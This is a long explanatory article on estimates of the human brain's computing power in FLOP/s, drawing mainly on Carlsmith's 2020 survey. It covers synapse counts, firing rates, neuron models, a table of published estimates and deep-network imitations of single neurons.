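# The Computing Power of the Human Brain Compared with Digital Hardware and Its Limits

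## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

The human brain and the digital computer both turn incoming information into outgoing information, and people have tried to measure them on one scale since at least 1958, when the mathematician John von Neumann did so. The usual scale is the number of simple arithmetic steps per second. Engineers can measure this for a computer by timing it on a test problem. A brain has no arithmetic unit to time, so estimates of its computing power rest on indirect evidence: counts of its cells and connections, simulations of them, machines that do some of the same work, and the energy the brain consumes. Researchers have compared these estimates with the computing power of existing computers and of the best computers that anyone could ever build.

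The philosopher Nick Bostrom made both comparisons in two sentences of *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that would far surpass the human intellect. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, a web page by a group that studies the future of AI, reprints the passage. It follows a list of hardware advantages that Bostrom expected digital minds to have, such as faster components and faster internal signals, and it contains three claims:

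- In 2014 the computing power of the brain still compared favourably with that of digital computers.
- The best supercomputers were reaching performance "within the range of plausible estimates of the brain's processing power".
- The ultimate limits of hardware are "vastly higher than those of biological computing substrates", meaning anything that computes with living cells.

The first two claims are compatible only because the range of estimates is wide. A machine can exceed the low estimates and still fall short of the high ones. But a wider range is also easier for a machine to fall within, so the second claim means little until someone gives reasons to discard part of the range.

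The third claim has no date attached, and it covers enhanced brains as well as ordinary ones. In September 2014 Bostrom repeated it in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, this time saying that the limits of machines exceed those of a biological cortex "however far enhanced". Bostrom was responding to the hope that genetic engineering might let people keep pace with machines. This wording compares the best possible hardware with the best possible brain tissue, so a figure for one ordinary brain is only part of what is needed to judge the claim.

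Most of the early estimates came from people who wanted to forecast when AI would match human intelligence. The roboticist Hans Moravec started in the early 1970s, when work on computer vision showed that the laboratory's mainframe was far too slow for even that one function. His adviser John McCarthy, a founder of the field, held that existing computers were fast enough and that AI lacked only theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec instead estimated how much computing power the brain's work would require, then projected the falling price of computers to predict when machines would reach that level. Moravec (2004) recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that the forecast kept changing. In 1974 it was about ten years, given an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme. By the end of the 1970s it was about twenty years, in a supercomputer. In the mid-1980s it was 2020 or 2030 in a $10,000 machine,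 and in the 1990s about 2030 in a $1,000 one. Over that period the funding had not come, and Moravec had also raised his estimate of the brain's computing power a hundredfold.

Others made the same calculation. The inventor Kurzweil (2005), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, expected $1,000 to buy the computing capacity of one human brain around 2023 and that of the human race around 2049. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, used a low and a high estimate of the brain's computing power and concluded that supercomputers would reach the low one between 2004 and 2008 and the high one between 2015 and 2024.

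### Neurons, spikes and synapses

Understanding any of these estimates requires a little neuroscience. The outline here comes from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a long survey that Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts.

A neuron is a cell that specialises in signalling. Branches called dendrites receive signals from other cells, and a long fibre, the axon, carries signals away and splits into many endings. Pumps in the cell's membrane keep electrically charged atoms (ions) at different concentrations inside and outside, which produces a voltage across the membrane of about −70 millivolts at rest. Incoming signals push this voltage up or down. If it reaches a threshold of around −55 millivolts, channels in the membrane open, ions rush in, and the voltage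 briefly jumps. This jump, called a spike or action potential, travels down the axon to all its endings.

Each ending faces another cell across a very thin gap, at a junction called a synapse. When a spike arrives there, calcium flows into the ending and can cause small sacs to release chemicals called neurotransmitters into the gap. These bind to receptors on the receiving neuron and open channels in its membrane, which shifts its voltage a little, towards firing at some synapses and away from it at others. Most estimates of the brain's computing power count the spikes that arrive at synapses.

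Modellers often reduce a spike's effect on the receiving neuron to a single number, the synaptic weight, which gives the effect's expected size and direction. In the simplest models, a neuron keeps a running total, adds a synapse's weight whenever a spike arrives there, and fires when the total passes a threshold. The weights change with the history of activity on both sides of the synapse, and neuroscientists think much of learning consists of these changes.

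The brain also signals in other ways. Some chemicals spread through the tissue and affect whole groups of cells, some neurons pass current directly to their neighbours, and non-neuronal cells called glia respond to activity around them and may influence it. Experts disagree about how much these contribute to thought, and neuroscience does not yet have the tools to settle the question. For example, nobody can record from all the synapses of one neuron at once in a living animal.

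### Floating-point operations

Computers store many numbers as floating-point numbers, a form like scientific notation in which some significant digits are multiplied by a base raised to a power, as in 6.02 × 10^23. Adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing two of them is one floating-point operation, or FLOP. A count of FLOP measures the size of a job, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of a machine. A machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s takes a thousand seconds to do a job of 10^18 FLOP.

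A petaflop/s is 10^15 FLOP/s, and an exaflop/s is 10^18 FLOP/s, which is three orders of magnitude (factors of ten) larger. Estimates of the brain's computing power usually have an error of at least one order of magnitude, so a difference of a factor of two or three hardly matters.

Precision is the number of bits, or binary digits, that a computer uses for each number. Scientific simulations usually need 64 bits, while much AI work needs only 16, 8 or fewer, and a chip can do many more operations per second on shorter numbers. The same chip therefore has several FLOP/s ratings, and anyone comparing a computer with a brain has to say which one they are using. Older estimates are also harder to compare because they use other units. Moravec counted millions of instructions per second, Kurzweil counted "calculations" and Bostrom "ops". Carlsmith, in using Moravec's figures, assumed that one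 calculation is about one FLOP.

A computer with enough FLOP/s for a task may still be unable to do it, because the task also requires enough memory and fast enough movement of data between memory and processor to keep the processor from sitting idle. Carlsmith mentions the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who ran a large brain simulation whose synaptic weights would have taken about 10,000 terabytes to store. He didn't have that much memory, so he had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. To isolate the arithmetic, Carlsmith assumed that memory and communication are adequate but not absurdly abundant, because a machine with a big enough memory could look up every answer in a giant table and calculate almost nothing.

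### Why the brain has no single FLOP/s figure

Carlsmith compares estimating the brain's computing power to planning a bridge. A builder wants to cross a river and wonders whether the available bricks are enough. The only similar bridge anyone knows of is made of steel. The builder can work out how many bricks would do the work of that much steel and conclude that, say, 100,000 would be enough. A better design might need far fewer, so 100,000 is not necessarily the minimum. Asking how many bricks the steel bridge is *equivalent* to has no answer until the person asking explains what they want to know.

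"The FLOP/s of the brain" is a question of that kind, and Carlsmith distinguished four things that people might mean by it.

They might mean the fewest FLOP/s that could perform the brain's tasks by any method. This idea is clear enough, but the brain is poor evidence about that minimum, just as one steel bridge is poor evidence about the most economical bridge possible. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, whom Carlsmith consulted, expected the brain to do at least some tasks nearly optimally while using most of its resources. That would make the brain better evidence about the minimum, but Carlsmith did not investigate whether Christiano was right.

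They might mean the FLOP/s needed to do the tasks in a brain-like way, but then someone has to say how brain-like. A program could divide its work between two halves, as the brain does between its hemispheres, yet work nothing like a brain within each half. At the other extreme, simulating every molecule would be faithful but hugely wasteful. Carlsmith illustrates the problem with the MOS 6502, an old microprocessor, running the game Donkey Kong. The FLOP/s needed to play the game "the way the chip does it" depend on whether one copies each transistor, only the logic gates that the transistors make up, or only the overall architecture. A sound method should also return the right speed when applied to a computer whose speed is known, and such definitions tend to fail this test. For example, a transistor-by-transistor simulation of a graphics chip would need far more FLOP/s than the chip performs.

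A third meaning adds the condition that human engineers, a given training method, or a search like evolution could actually find the system whose FLOP/s are being counted. Forecasters care most about this meaning, and Carlsmith's favourite version of it is the FLOP/s of the first human-built systems that do the tasks. But estimating it requires predicting the course of a research field, and knowledge of neurons helps little with that.

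Finally, people may be comparing the brain directly with engineered computers and asking how many operations per second it carries out. The answer depends on what one treats as a basic operation. The brain opens and closes many more ion channels per second than it sends spikes through synapses, and the meaning of "operation" gives no reason to prefer one count over the other. Carlsmith thought a subtler analogy was more promising. It asks for the fewest FLOP/s that would match the hardest thing an arbitrarily skilled programmer could make a machine do. This gives the right answer for an ordinary computer, but for a brain one must first decide what counts as programming. Teaching it through conversation and books might count and rewiring it presumably would not, but the line between them is hard to draw.

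The later sections use a less demanding standard from Carlsmith, the *sufficient budget*. This is a number of FLOP/s that would be enough, with the right software, to do every cognitive task that a human brain can do. It need not be the smallest such number, and the software need not resemble the brain, because only inputs and outputs count. Carlsmith's examples of tasks include reading a description of a hard software problem and producing working code within an hour, and reviewing a paper for the journal *Nature* within a week. The definition does not address whether the machine would be conscious. It assumes that an ordinary, non-quantum computer can in principle perform all these tasks, which most scientists accept, though some philosophers and physicists have disputed it.

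Two correct budgets can differ enormously, because if 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, then so is 10^20. This explains part of the spread in published estimates, which range from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s according to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*. Some of the rest comes from estimates of different quantities, such as the computing power needed to simulate the brain's chemistry.

The choice of sense also affects Bostrom's two claims differently. If there is good reason to think a certain budget is sufficient, a computer that exceeds it has the arithmetic speed for human-level work, which is the kind of evidence that supports the second claim. Supporting the first claim, that the brain was still ahead, requires a reason to think that the computers of 2014 had too few FLOP/s under any software. Falling short of a sufficient budget does not show this, because the true minimum may be far lower.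 Carlsmith noted that it is generally easier to show that some amount is enough than that it is strictly required.

### Hardware, software and training

A budget is called sufficient if it is enough with the right software. Without that software, a computer does nothing of interest, however fast it is. Software here includes trained models, whose behaviour comes from data rather than from instructions written by a programmer.

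The early forecasters knew this but disagreed about how much it mattered. Moravec (1998) wrote in *Power and Presence* that "the arrival of intelligent machines is paced by the growth of computing power". In an exchange of messages that March, the economist Robin Hanson argued to Moravec that if progress depended on the speed of the typical researcher's computer, one could speed it up by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest (Hanson and Moravec 1998). Bostrom (1998) treated software as a separate problem, to be solved by learning how the brain learns, and made "a wild guess" that neuroscience would need fifteen years to find out enough.

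Later events favour treating hardware and human-level AI separately, because the hardware arrived within the forecast window without the AI. In October 2005 Bostrom added a note to the paper saying that IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer had passed the lower of the two figures for the brain, and that there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. This is not a conclusive test, because the figure may have been too low and Bostrom had allowed up to ten more years for AI researchers to get access to machines of that class.

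Modern machine learning turns part of the software problem back into a hardware problem, because training a system takes computation, usually far more than running it once. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 10^10 FLOP to label one picture and took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much. A machine running at one petaflop/s could label 100,000 pictures in a second but would need nearly three hours for the training. The game-playing system AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing about five million games against itself, each of which required running the system many times.

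Two decades earlier, Moravec (1998) had described a use for this separation. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, he imagined factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as any that would fit in a robot, working through large training sets and then copying the results into many cheaper machines. Animals have to learn individually, whereas a program can be trained once and copied. That training still has to be done, and a sufficient budget covers only running the program. A laboratory could own a computer that meets the budget but lack the computation and data to train a program worth running on it.

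## Estimates from counting neurons, synapses and spikes

Most published figures for the brain's computing power come from one multiplication:

operations per second = number of synapses × average firing rate × operations per spike through a synapse

The number of synapses times the average firing rate gives the number of spikes that arrive at synapses each second, with each arrival counted as one *spike through a synapse*. Anatomists and physiologists can measure synapse counts and firing rates at least roughly, but nobody can measure the number of operations per arrival, because it depends on how much of what happens at a synapse matters for thinking.

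Carlsmith calls this the mechanistic method because it involves estimating how much arithmetic would reproduce the brain's mechanisms. The argument for ignoring most of the chemistry inside a cell is that it can affect a person's performance only by changing the signals the cell sends out. A model that gets every cell's signals right will therefore do the brain's tasks, whatever else it omits. The estimated amount of computation is enough for those tasks, provided the model has not left out anything that alters the signals.

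In 1998 Bostrom estimated the brain's computing power by assuming 10^11 neurons, 5 × 10^3 synapses per neuron, an average of 100 signals per second at each synapse, and 5 bits per signal. These figures give 5 × 10^14 synapses, 5 × 10^16 signals per second and 2.5 × 10^17 bits per second, which Bostrom reported as 10^17 "ops". The rounding hardly matters, but Bostrom also counted each bit as an operation without justifying it, which matters a little more. A computer can add a 5-bit number in one step, so counting one addition per signal would have given 5 × 10^16 operations per second.

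Bostrom thought the true value could not be much higher than 10^17 but might be much lower. Large pools of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise, which makes many of the spikes redundant. A programmer who understood the circuit might replace a block of 1,000 neurons with something that needs far less computation. At 100 spikes per second, a neuron fires once every 10 milliseconds, and a simulation that followed events to the nearest millisecond would need about ten times as many operations. Bostrom considered this but did not raise his total because he suspected that his other inputs were already too high, and later evidence supports him on the firing rate.

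### How often neurons fire

Carlsmith's 2020 estimate uses a similar number of synapses but a far lower firing rate. The best count of neurons, by Azevedo and colleagues in 2009, is about 86 billion, which Carlsmith rounds to 10^11. Synapses are harder to count because they are visible only under an electron microscope and start to decay soon after death. Most estimates fall between 1,000 and 10,000 per neuron, or 10^14 to 10^15 in all.

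Some neurons can fire more than 100 times per second. In slices of human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, certain fast-spiking cells have averaged over 300 at their peak. Recordings from living animals usually show much lower rates, between 0.01 and 10 spikes per second.

The best reason to believe in a low average firing rate is the energy that a neuron uses after each spike to pump ions back across its membrane. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie added up this energy use in *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (2003) and, as Carlsmith reports, concluded that the cortex has enough energy for an average of only 0.16 spikes per second per neuron. When Lennie chose values that all tended to understate the energy used per spike, his estimate rose to 0.94. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 would take more than the whole body uses. These figures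 rule out Bostrom's average of 100, and even an average of 10 would mean Lennie was wrong by one or two orders of magnitude.

Electrode recordings may also overstate how active the brain is. Experimenters find neurons by detecting their spikes, so they can easily miss cells that seldom fire. Shoham and colleagues (2005) argued that such "silent" neurons may be very common, and by one estimate they make up more than 90% of the cat's primary visual cortex. If so, firing rates averaged over recorded cells describe only the most active neurons.

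AI Impacts combined several kinds of evidence into a best guess of 0.1 to 2 spikes per second. Carlsmith gave most weight to the energy argument and used 0.1 to 1, although the experts he spoke to tended to use 1 to 10. Multiplied by 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, his rate gives 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second. Bostrom's inputs give 5 × 10^16. Changing only his firing rate, from 100 spikes per second to 1, gives 5 × 10^14, which is within Carlsmith's range, so the firing rate accounts for nearly all of the disagreement. Carlsmith also suspected that the brain's energy supply might rule out some combinations, such as a very high synapse count with a high firing rate. If so, the top of his range is too high.

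### What a spike through a synapse costs to model

The simplest estimate is one FLOP for each spike arriving at a synapse, to add the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's running total. Some researchers also count a multiplication, because artificial neural networks multiply each weight by the activity of the sending unit. But a spike either happens or does not, so the weight would only be multiplied by one or zero. The activity of an artificial unit corresponds better to a firing rate, which a neuron needs several spikes to convey, so two operations per rate come to fewer than two per spike.

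These additions need little precision. One estimate puts the resolution of a neuron's voltage at 6 to 7 bits, and another puts the information stored in a synapse at 4.7 bits or more. Some experiments suggest that certain synapses have only two distinguishable strengths. Carlsmith guessed that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough, so his figures are in 8-bit operations and are not directly comparable with a supercomputer's rating for 64-bit operations.

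Real synapses are more complicated than an addition. A spike releases a sac of neurotransmitter only some of the time, with a probability from under 10% to over 90%, depending on the synapse. A program could imitate this with little computation by using random numbers. But the neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told Carlsmith it was an open question whether the brain controls this randomness in ways that would take more computation to copy. The effect of a spike also rises and fades over some milliseconds as channels open and close, and the shape of this rise and fall can determine whether two inputs add up to a new spike. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOP for this in 2010. Two of the experts Carlsmith consulted thought a model could summarise the shape easily or leave it out.

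Carlsmith set the upper figure at 100 FLOP per spike through a synapse, which covers Sarpeshkar's 40 and leaves room for things he might have missed. Multiplying 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second by 1 to 100 FLOP each gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. There is little evidence for the top of that range, since the 100 is mostly a safety margin.

### Deciding when to fire

So far the sum covers only the delivery of spikes. A simulation must also compute when each neuron fires in response. Synapses outnumber neurons by a factor of a thousand or more, but a simulation that checks every neuron once per millisecond makes 1,000 checks per second on a cell that fires at most about once in that time. Updating the neurons can therefore take roughly as much computation as delivering the spikes.

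The cost then depends on the neuron model. Carlsmith took examples from the simplest kind used in AI up to a classic of physiology:

- A ReLU, the rule by which many artificial neurons pass on a positive total unchanged and turn a negative one into zero, takes about 1 FLOP. At one check every 10 milliseconds, that is 100 FLOP/s per neuron and 10^13 for the brain.
- Eugene Izhikevich's spiking model has two equations and reproduces many firing patterns seen in real cells. It takes 13 FLOP per millisecond, or roughly 10^4 FLOP/s per neuron and 10^15 for the brain.
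- The Hodgkin-Huxley model follows the flow of different ions through the membrane with a set of differential equations. It takes 120 FLOP per tenth of a millisecond, or about 10^6 FLOP/s per neuron and 10^17 for the brain.

Carlsmith thought the Hodgkin-Huxley model was more than enough and used it for his upper figure. He thought so because simpler models predict real spikes fairly well, very simple units are useful in AI, and he had the impression that a substantial fraction of computational neuroscientists with a view on the matter, perhaps a majority, would agree. He took the operation counts from Izhikevich without checking them. The main reason this part of the budget could be too low is that dendrites may do much more processing than a model with one voltage per cell can represent.

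Simulating neurons could also take less computation. Christiano suggested that a program could collect a neuron's inputs over a longer period and then calculate all its output spikes for that period at once. Sarpeshkar counted a millisecond of Hodgkin-Huxley simulation only when the neuron fires. At his assumed rate of 5 spikes per second, 10^11 neurons would need about 6 × 10^14 FLOP/s instead of 10^17.

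### Learning

An estimate of the computing power needed for everything a person can do has to include learning, because a brain that could not change would fail at any task it had to learn. Carlsmith called learning one of the largest uncertainties in the method, because neuroscientists do not agree on how the brain learns.

Some of the changes are too rare to add much to the estimate. In adult mice, only 3% to 5% of dendritic spines, the small bumps where many synapses sit, appear or disappear over two weeks. An adult human gains perhaps hundreds of new neurons a day. Even if each of these changes required a very large calculation, the total would be small compared with the computation for 10^14 spikes through synapses every second.

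Changes in synaptic weight happen more often, and the computation they take depends on the learning rule. A Hebbian rule strengthens or weakens a synapse according to the spikes on its two sides, which takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Gradient descent, the usual way to train artificial networks, works backwards through the network to find how each weight contributed to an error. That takes about as much computation as running the network forwards, roughly doubling the total. Methods that also track how the slope of the error changes would take vastly more, but Carlsmith found nobody who thought the brain used them. Benna and Fusi (2016) proposed synapses with several interacting variables, some fast and some slow, so that new memories would not wipe out old ones. Carlsmith estimated very roughly that this would take 2 to 30 times as much computation as a model with one number per synapse.

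Lennie's energy figures also suggest that accounting for learning would less than double the estimate of the brain's computation. Signalling by spikes, including maintaining the resting voltage, uses more than half of the energy consumed by the neocortex, the largest part of the cortex, which leaves less than half for learning. This is weak evidence because it assumes that computation is proportional to energy use, and some processes that use little energy take a great deal of arithmetic to simulate.

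For learning, several of the experts favoured 1 to 100 FLOP per spike through a synapse. Carlsmith settled on the same range but added that the true figure might be negligible. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording disagreed with basing the estimate on synapses alone. He suggested that the brain might also learn by adjusting its ion channels, which far outnumber its synapses.

### Chemicals, glia and electric fields

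Some of the brain's other signals clearly affect behaviour, but they matter here only if they would add much to an estimate of computing power that already covers spikes and learning. Carlsmith compared their speed, precision and prevalence with those of ordinary synapses.

Many neuromodulators, chemicals that act on whole groups of cells, drift slowly through the fluid between cells. A neuron may have to fire several hundred times to release a single packet of neuropeptide, a type of neuromodulator. A model could therefore simulate these signals with far fewer updates than it needs for synapses.

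Glia are a more serious candidate. In zebrafish, glia called astrocytes add up evidence that the animal's actions are not working and then trigger a change of behaviour. Better counts give about one glial cell per neuron, rather than the ten that biologists long believed. If each glial cell took as much computation to model as a neuron, the total would at most double. By one estimate, a non-neuronal cell uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron, which makes it unlikely that glia do most of the brain's processing.

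Carlsmith was less sure about electrical synapses, where current passes directly from cell to cell. They are less common than chemical synapses, but a model may have to update them at every time step rather than only when a spike arrives. With millisecond steps and about one spike per second, they would require most of the computation unless chemical synapses outnumbered them by about a thousand to one. He left them out mainly because neuroscientists treat their role as minor. The electric fields that active neurons create seem easier to leave out, since they shift a neighbouring neuron's voltage by less than half a millivolt, and a resting neuron needs a shift of about 15 millivolts to fire.

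Carlsmith's best guess was that none of these mechanisms would add much, which left a total of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The estimates for delivering spikes, deciding when to fire and learning all span about the same range, but this agreement is not evidence that the range is right, because Carlsmith began with 1 FLOP per spike through a synapse, saw that a hundredfold margin would cover most of the complications, and chose round numbers to match.

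### Why published estimates differ

Others have used the same method since the 1950s. Von Neumann counted cells instead of synapses, and assumed that each of 10^10 nerve cells takes in about 14 yes-or-no impressions per second. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle, the chip designer Carver Mead, Kurzweil, Sarpeshkar and the physicist Max Tegmark all multiplied synapses by a rate. The most recent version is *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025), by Ma and Guo, two engineers at Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics. They counted one operation per spike for nearly every synapse on the neuron, and assumed that all 86 billion neurons fire at the fastest rate they physically can.

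| Estimate | Synapses | Spikes per second | Operations per spike through a synapse | Result per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann, 1958 | 10^10 cells | 14 per cell | 1 bit | about 10^11 bits |
| Merkle, 1989 | 10^15 | 10 | 1 | 10^16 operations |
| Mead, 1990 | 10^16 | 10 | 1 | 10^16 operations (the product is 10^17) |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 5 × 10^14 | 100 | 5 bits | 10^17 operations |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10^14 | 200 | 1 | 2 × 10^16 calculations |
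| Sarpeshkar, 2010 | 2.4 × 10^14 | 5 | 50 | 6 × 10^16 FLOP |
| Tegmark, 2017 | 10^15 | 1 | 1 | 10^15 FLOP |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 0.1 to 1 | 1 to 100 | 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP |
| Ma and Guo, 2025 | about 10^14 to 10^15 | 1,000 to 2,000 | 1 | 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.72 × 10^18 FLOP |

Several of these results lie close to 10^16, but they do not confirm one another. Kurzweil assumed a tenth as many synapses as Merkle and a firing rate twenty times as high, and the two differences nearly cancelled. As Carlsmith pointed out, the estimates also share a method, so if the method is wrong, none of them is a good guide. The results also depend heavily on the number of operations counted per spike through a synapse. In a later estimate, from 2005, Kurzweil allowed 1,000 calculations per spike to cover interactions within dendrites, and arrived at 10^19.

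Differences in units also account for some of the spread. In 1996 the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas multiplied 10^13 synapses by 10 spikes per second to get 10^14 bits per second. He then divided by 64, because supercomputers then worked on 64-bit numbers, and reported about 10^12 FLOP/s. Bostrom counted each bit as a full operation, which gives a figure 64 times higher for the same brain.

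Ma and Guo's range of 86 petaflop/s to 1.72 exaflop/s is high because they used the maximum firing rate allowed by the refractory period, the short time after a spike in which a neuron cannot fire again. A brain could not sustain that rate, since on Lennie's figures an average of 13 spikes per second would use more energy than the whole body does. Manufacturers also quote peak speeds for chips, but a chip can run near its peak for hours. At one spike per second, the same formula gives about 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s.

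Their second method gives an even higher figure, 6.24 exaflop/s, based on the brain's storage capacity. They calculated that capacity by assuming that neurons can tell moments apart down to the Planck time, about 5 × 10^-44 seconds. Real neurons respond over about a millisecond, so the estimate deserves little weight.

Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, estimated one human brain at 10^16 FLOP/s, the middle of a literature range of 10^15 to 10^17, with an error of at least a factor of ten either way. According to Sharma, estimates vary because people count different things as operations. Counting spikes crossing synapses gives the low end, and including processing in dendrites and slower chemical and glial signals raises the figure. Carlsmith's range extends a hundred times lower because Carlsmith assumed that synapses receive fewer spikes.

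*More than MACs* (2025), an engineering paper on brain-inspired chips, also uses a low firing rate, a mean of 0.7 spikes per second. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, this comes to 7 × 10^13 to 7 × 10^14 synaptic operations per second.

Estimates for brain emulation (software that reproduces how a particular brain works) cover a far wider range. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes the hardware requirements as "radically uncertain" and repeats a range of 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s that Sandberg and Bostrom published in 2008. The range is so wide mainly because it is unclear how much biological detail a faithful copy needs.

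### How the count could be too low

The estimates above assume that a synapse needs no computation when no spike is arriving. This greatly lowers them, because synapses receive only 0.1 to 1 spikes per second on average. A program that had to update all 10^14 to 10^15 synapses every millisecond would need 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, even at 1 FLOP per update.

Whether the assumption holds depends on what happens at a synapse between spikes. If its weight stays fixed, nothing needs to be calculated. If some quantity decays at a known rate, the program can calculate the whole decay in one step when the next spike arrives. The synapse needs constant updating only if it keeps reacting to its surroundings in ways that can't be calculated in one step like this. Some simulators update every synapse at each time step by default. Others update neurons at each time step but synapses only when a spike arrives,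 so simulating a network doesn't require updating every synapse at each step.

Some circuits need even finer timing. Neurons in an owl's hearing system respond to differences of less than 10 microseconds in when a sound reaches each ear. Updating every synapse in a human brain once every 10 microseconds would take 10^19 to 10^20 operations per second. Carlsmith thought such cases might be rare enough to make little difference to the total.

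The basic measurements could also be wrong. The tenfold error in the number of glia lasted for decades, and Carlsmith was surprised by how uncertain many simple facts about the brain still are. The estimate could be too low for many such reasons, but they are correlated, so having many of them does not make it very likely that at least one is real. If synapses do complicated processing that no model can simplify, dendrites probably do too, and if synapses do not, several of the worries disappear at once.

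### How the count could be too high

The mechanistic method gives the wrong answer for a computer whose speed is known. Nvidia's V100, a graphics chip widely used for AI, has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times per second. Someone who did not know how the chip worked might count one FLOP per transistor per tick, as one might count one FLOP per spike through a synapse, and get 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip performs about 10^14 FLOP/s, so the estimate is about 200,000 times too high.

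Counting transistors fails as a way to estimate computing power because each floating-point operation is made up of many simpler logical steps and needs many transistors working together. Simulation runs into the same problem. The original MOS 6502 microprocessor ran at about 1 megahertz, but when programmers simulated it transistor by transistor on a computer with a 1-gigahertz clock, the simulation ran at about 1 kilohertz. Each simulated clock cycle therefore took roughly a million of the computer's own cycles.

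This is a good reason to distrust the method, but it isn't enough to correct the estimate. Nobody knows whether a synapse is more like a transistor or a complete arithmetic unit. If it is like a transistor, the brain's tasks might need far less than 10^13 FLOP/s, but if a single synapse or neuron computes as much as a whole circuit, one FLOP per spike is too few. Carlsmith saw no way to get from 2 × 10^19 to 10^14 without already knowing how the chip processes information.

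Recordings from groups of neurons offer more direct evidence that the count is too detailed. Wärnberg and Kumar (2017) reported that about ten numbers are enough to describe the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons. It would take thousands of numbers if the neurons acted independently. Noise may be part of the reason. A single neuron is unreliable, so the brain seems to spread one quantity over many cells, whereas a digital computer could store it once. Bostrom had this redundancy in mind when he suggested replacing blocks of 1,000 neurons.

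It is unclear how much computation this would save. Laboratory animals usually perform very simple tasks, and their neural activity might be more varied during harder ones. Even if a network's activity can be described briefly, calculating what it does next may still take a lot of computation, since that may depend on a huge number of stored weights. Carlsmith put the question at the top of his list for further work and thought the savings might be large.

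A cruder way to lower the total is to leave out parts of the brain. The cerebellum, at the back of the head, holds about 69 billion neurons, or 80% of the brain's total, and a few people born without one are reported to have nearly normal intelligence. Carlsmith doubted that this justifies cutting the estimate by 80%. The cerebellum has only about a tenth of the brain's mass and uses less than a tenth of its energy. It may also be essential for tasks that need fine control of movement, such as surgery, which an estimate covering everything the brain can do has to include.

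After weighing these points with the other evidence he studied, Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance with the right software. He gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed. These probabilities are his own judgments, and the field has no consensus. He also warned that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures. He found the arguments for a figure below the range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s stronger than those for a figure above it. His central figure of 10^15 is a hundredth of the one Bostrom published in 1998.

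## Evidence from detailed neuron models and brain simulations

Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s rests on the assumption that a fairly simple model of a neuron is good enough. One way to test this is to take the most realistic neuron model available and look for the program that reproduces its behaviour with the least computation. Another is to connect many model neurons into a simulated brain and compare its behaviour with a real animal's. Work on single neurons has produced an estimate as high as 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, although later work on the same neuron suggests a figure about a thousand times lower. Simulations of whole brains reveal less about computing power, because researchers lack much of the data needed to make them realistic.

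### Imitating one neuron with a deep network

Many models treat a neuron as a point that adds up its inputs. In a real neuron, the inputs arrive along a branching tree of dendrites and can affect one another before they reach the cell body. Dendrites also produce their own spikes. Carlsmith cites one set of recordings from living animals in which dendrites spiked 5 to 10 times as often as cell bodies. Point models may therefore leave out an important part of what a neuron computes.

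Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, tried to measure a neuron's complexity by training artificial networks to imitate one. Nobody can yet record all the inputs to a living neuron, so the networks imitated a detailed simulation of a pyramidal cell, a common type of cortical neuron, from layer 5 of a rat's cortex. The simulation divides the dendrites into many compartments, each with its own voltage and ion channels, and solves thousands of equations to track them. The researchers fed it random spikes and recorded its response. They then trained networks to predict, for every millisecond, whether the cell would spike and the voltage at its cell body.

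An artificial network passes numbers through layers of simple units, each of which adds up its weighted inputs and applies a nonlinear rule such as ReLU. A single unit was enough to imitate a simple point model of a neuron. For the layer 5 cell, networks that connected every unit in one layer to every unit in the next failed at every size the researchers tried. A good fit required a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at successive moments, with 7 layers and 128 channels (parallel units) in each. It scored 0.991 at predicting spikes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

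Most of the difficulty came from one kind of channel, the NMDA receptor, which passes much more current when the membrane around it is already at a raised voltage. The effect of a spike at one synapse therefore depends on what neighbouring synapses are doing, and it lasts for tens of milliseconds. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed these receptors from the simulated cell, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units imitated it equally well. (A hidden layer is one between the input and the output.)

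Carlsmith calculated what the larger network would cost to run. For each simulated millisecond:

- The first layer combines 1,278 inputs over 35 time steps in each of 128 channels, which takes about 5.7 million multiplications, each followed by an addition.
- Each of the other six layers combines 128 channels over 35 time steps in each of its own 128 channels, which takes about 3.4 million more for all six.

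This comes to roughly 10 million multiply-and-add steps per millisecond, or 10^10 per second. Each step is two FLOP, so one neuron needs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s and 10^11 neurons need about 2 × 10^21. That is 20,000 times the top of Carlsmith's own range. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, a page from the researchers' brain-science centre in Jerusalem, describes the result as one neuron matching 600 to 900 artificial ones. The computation is large despite this modest number of units because each one, even in the later layers, combines 4,480 numbers every millisecond.

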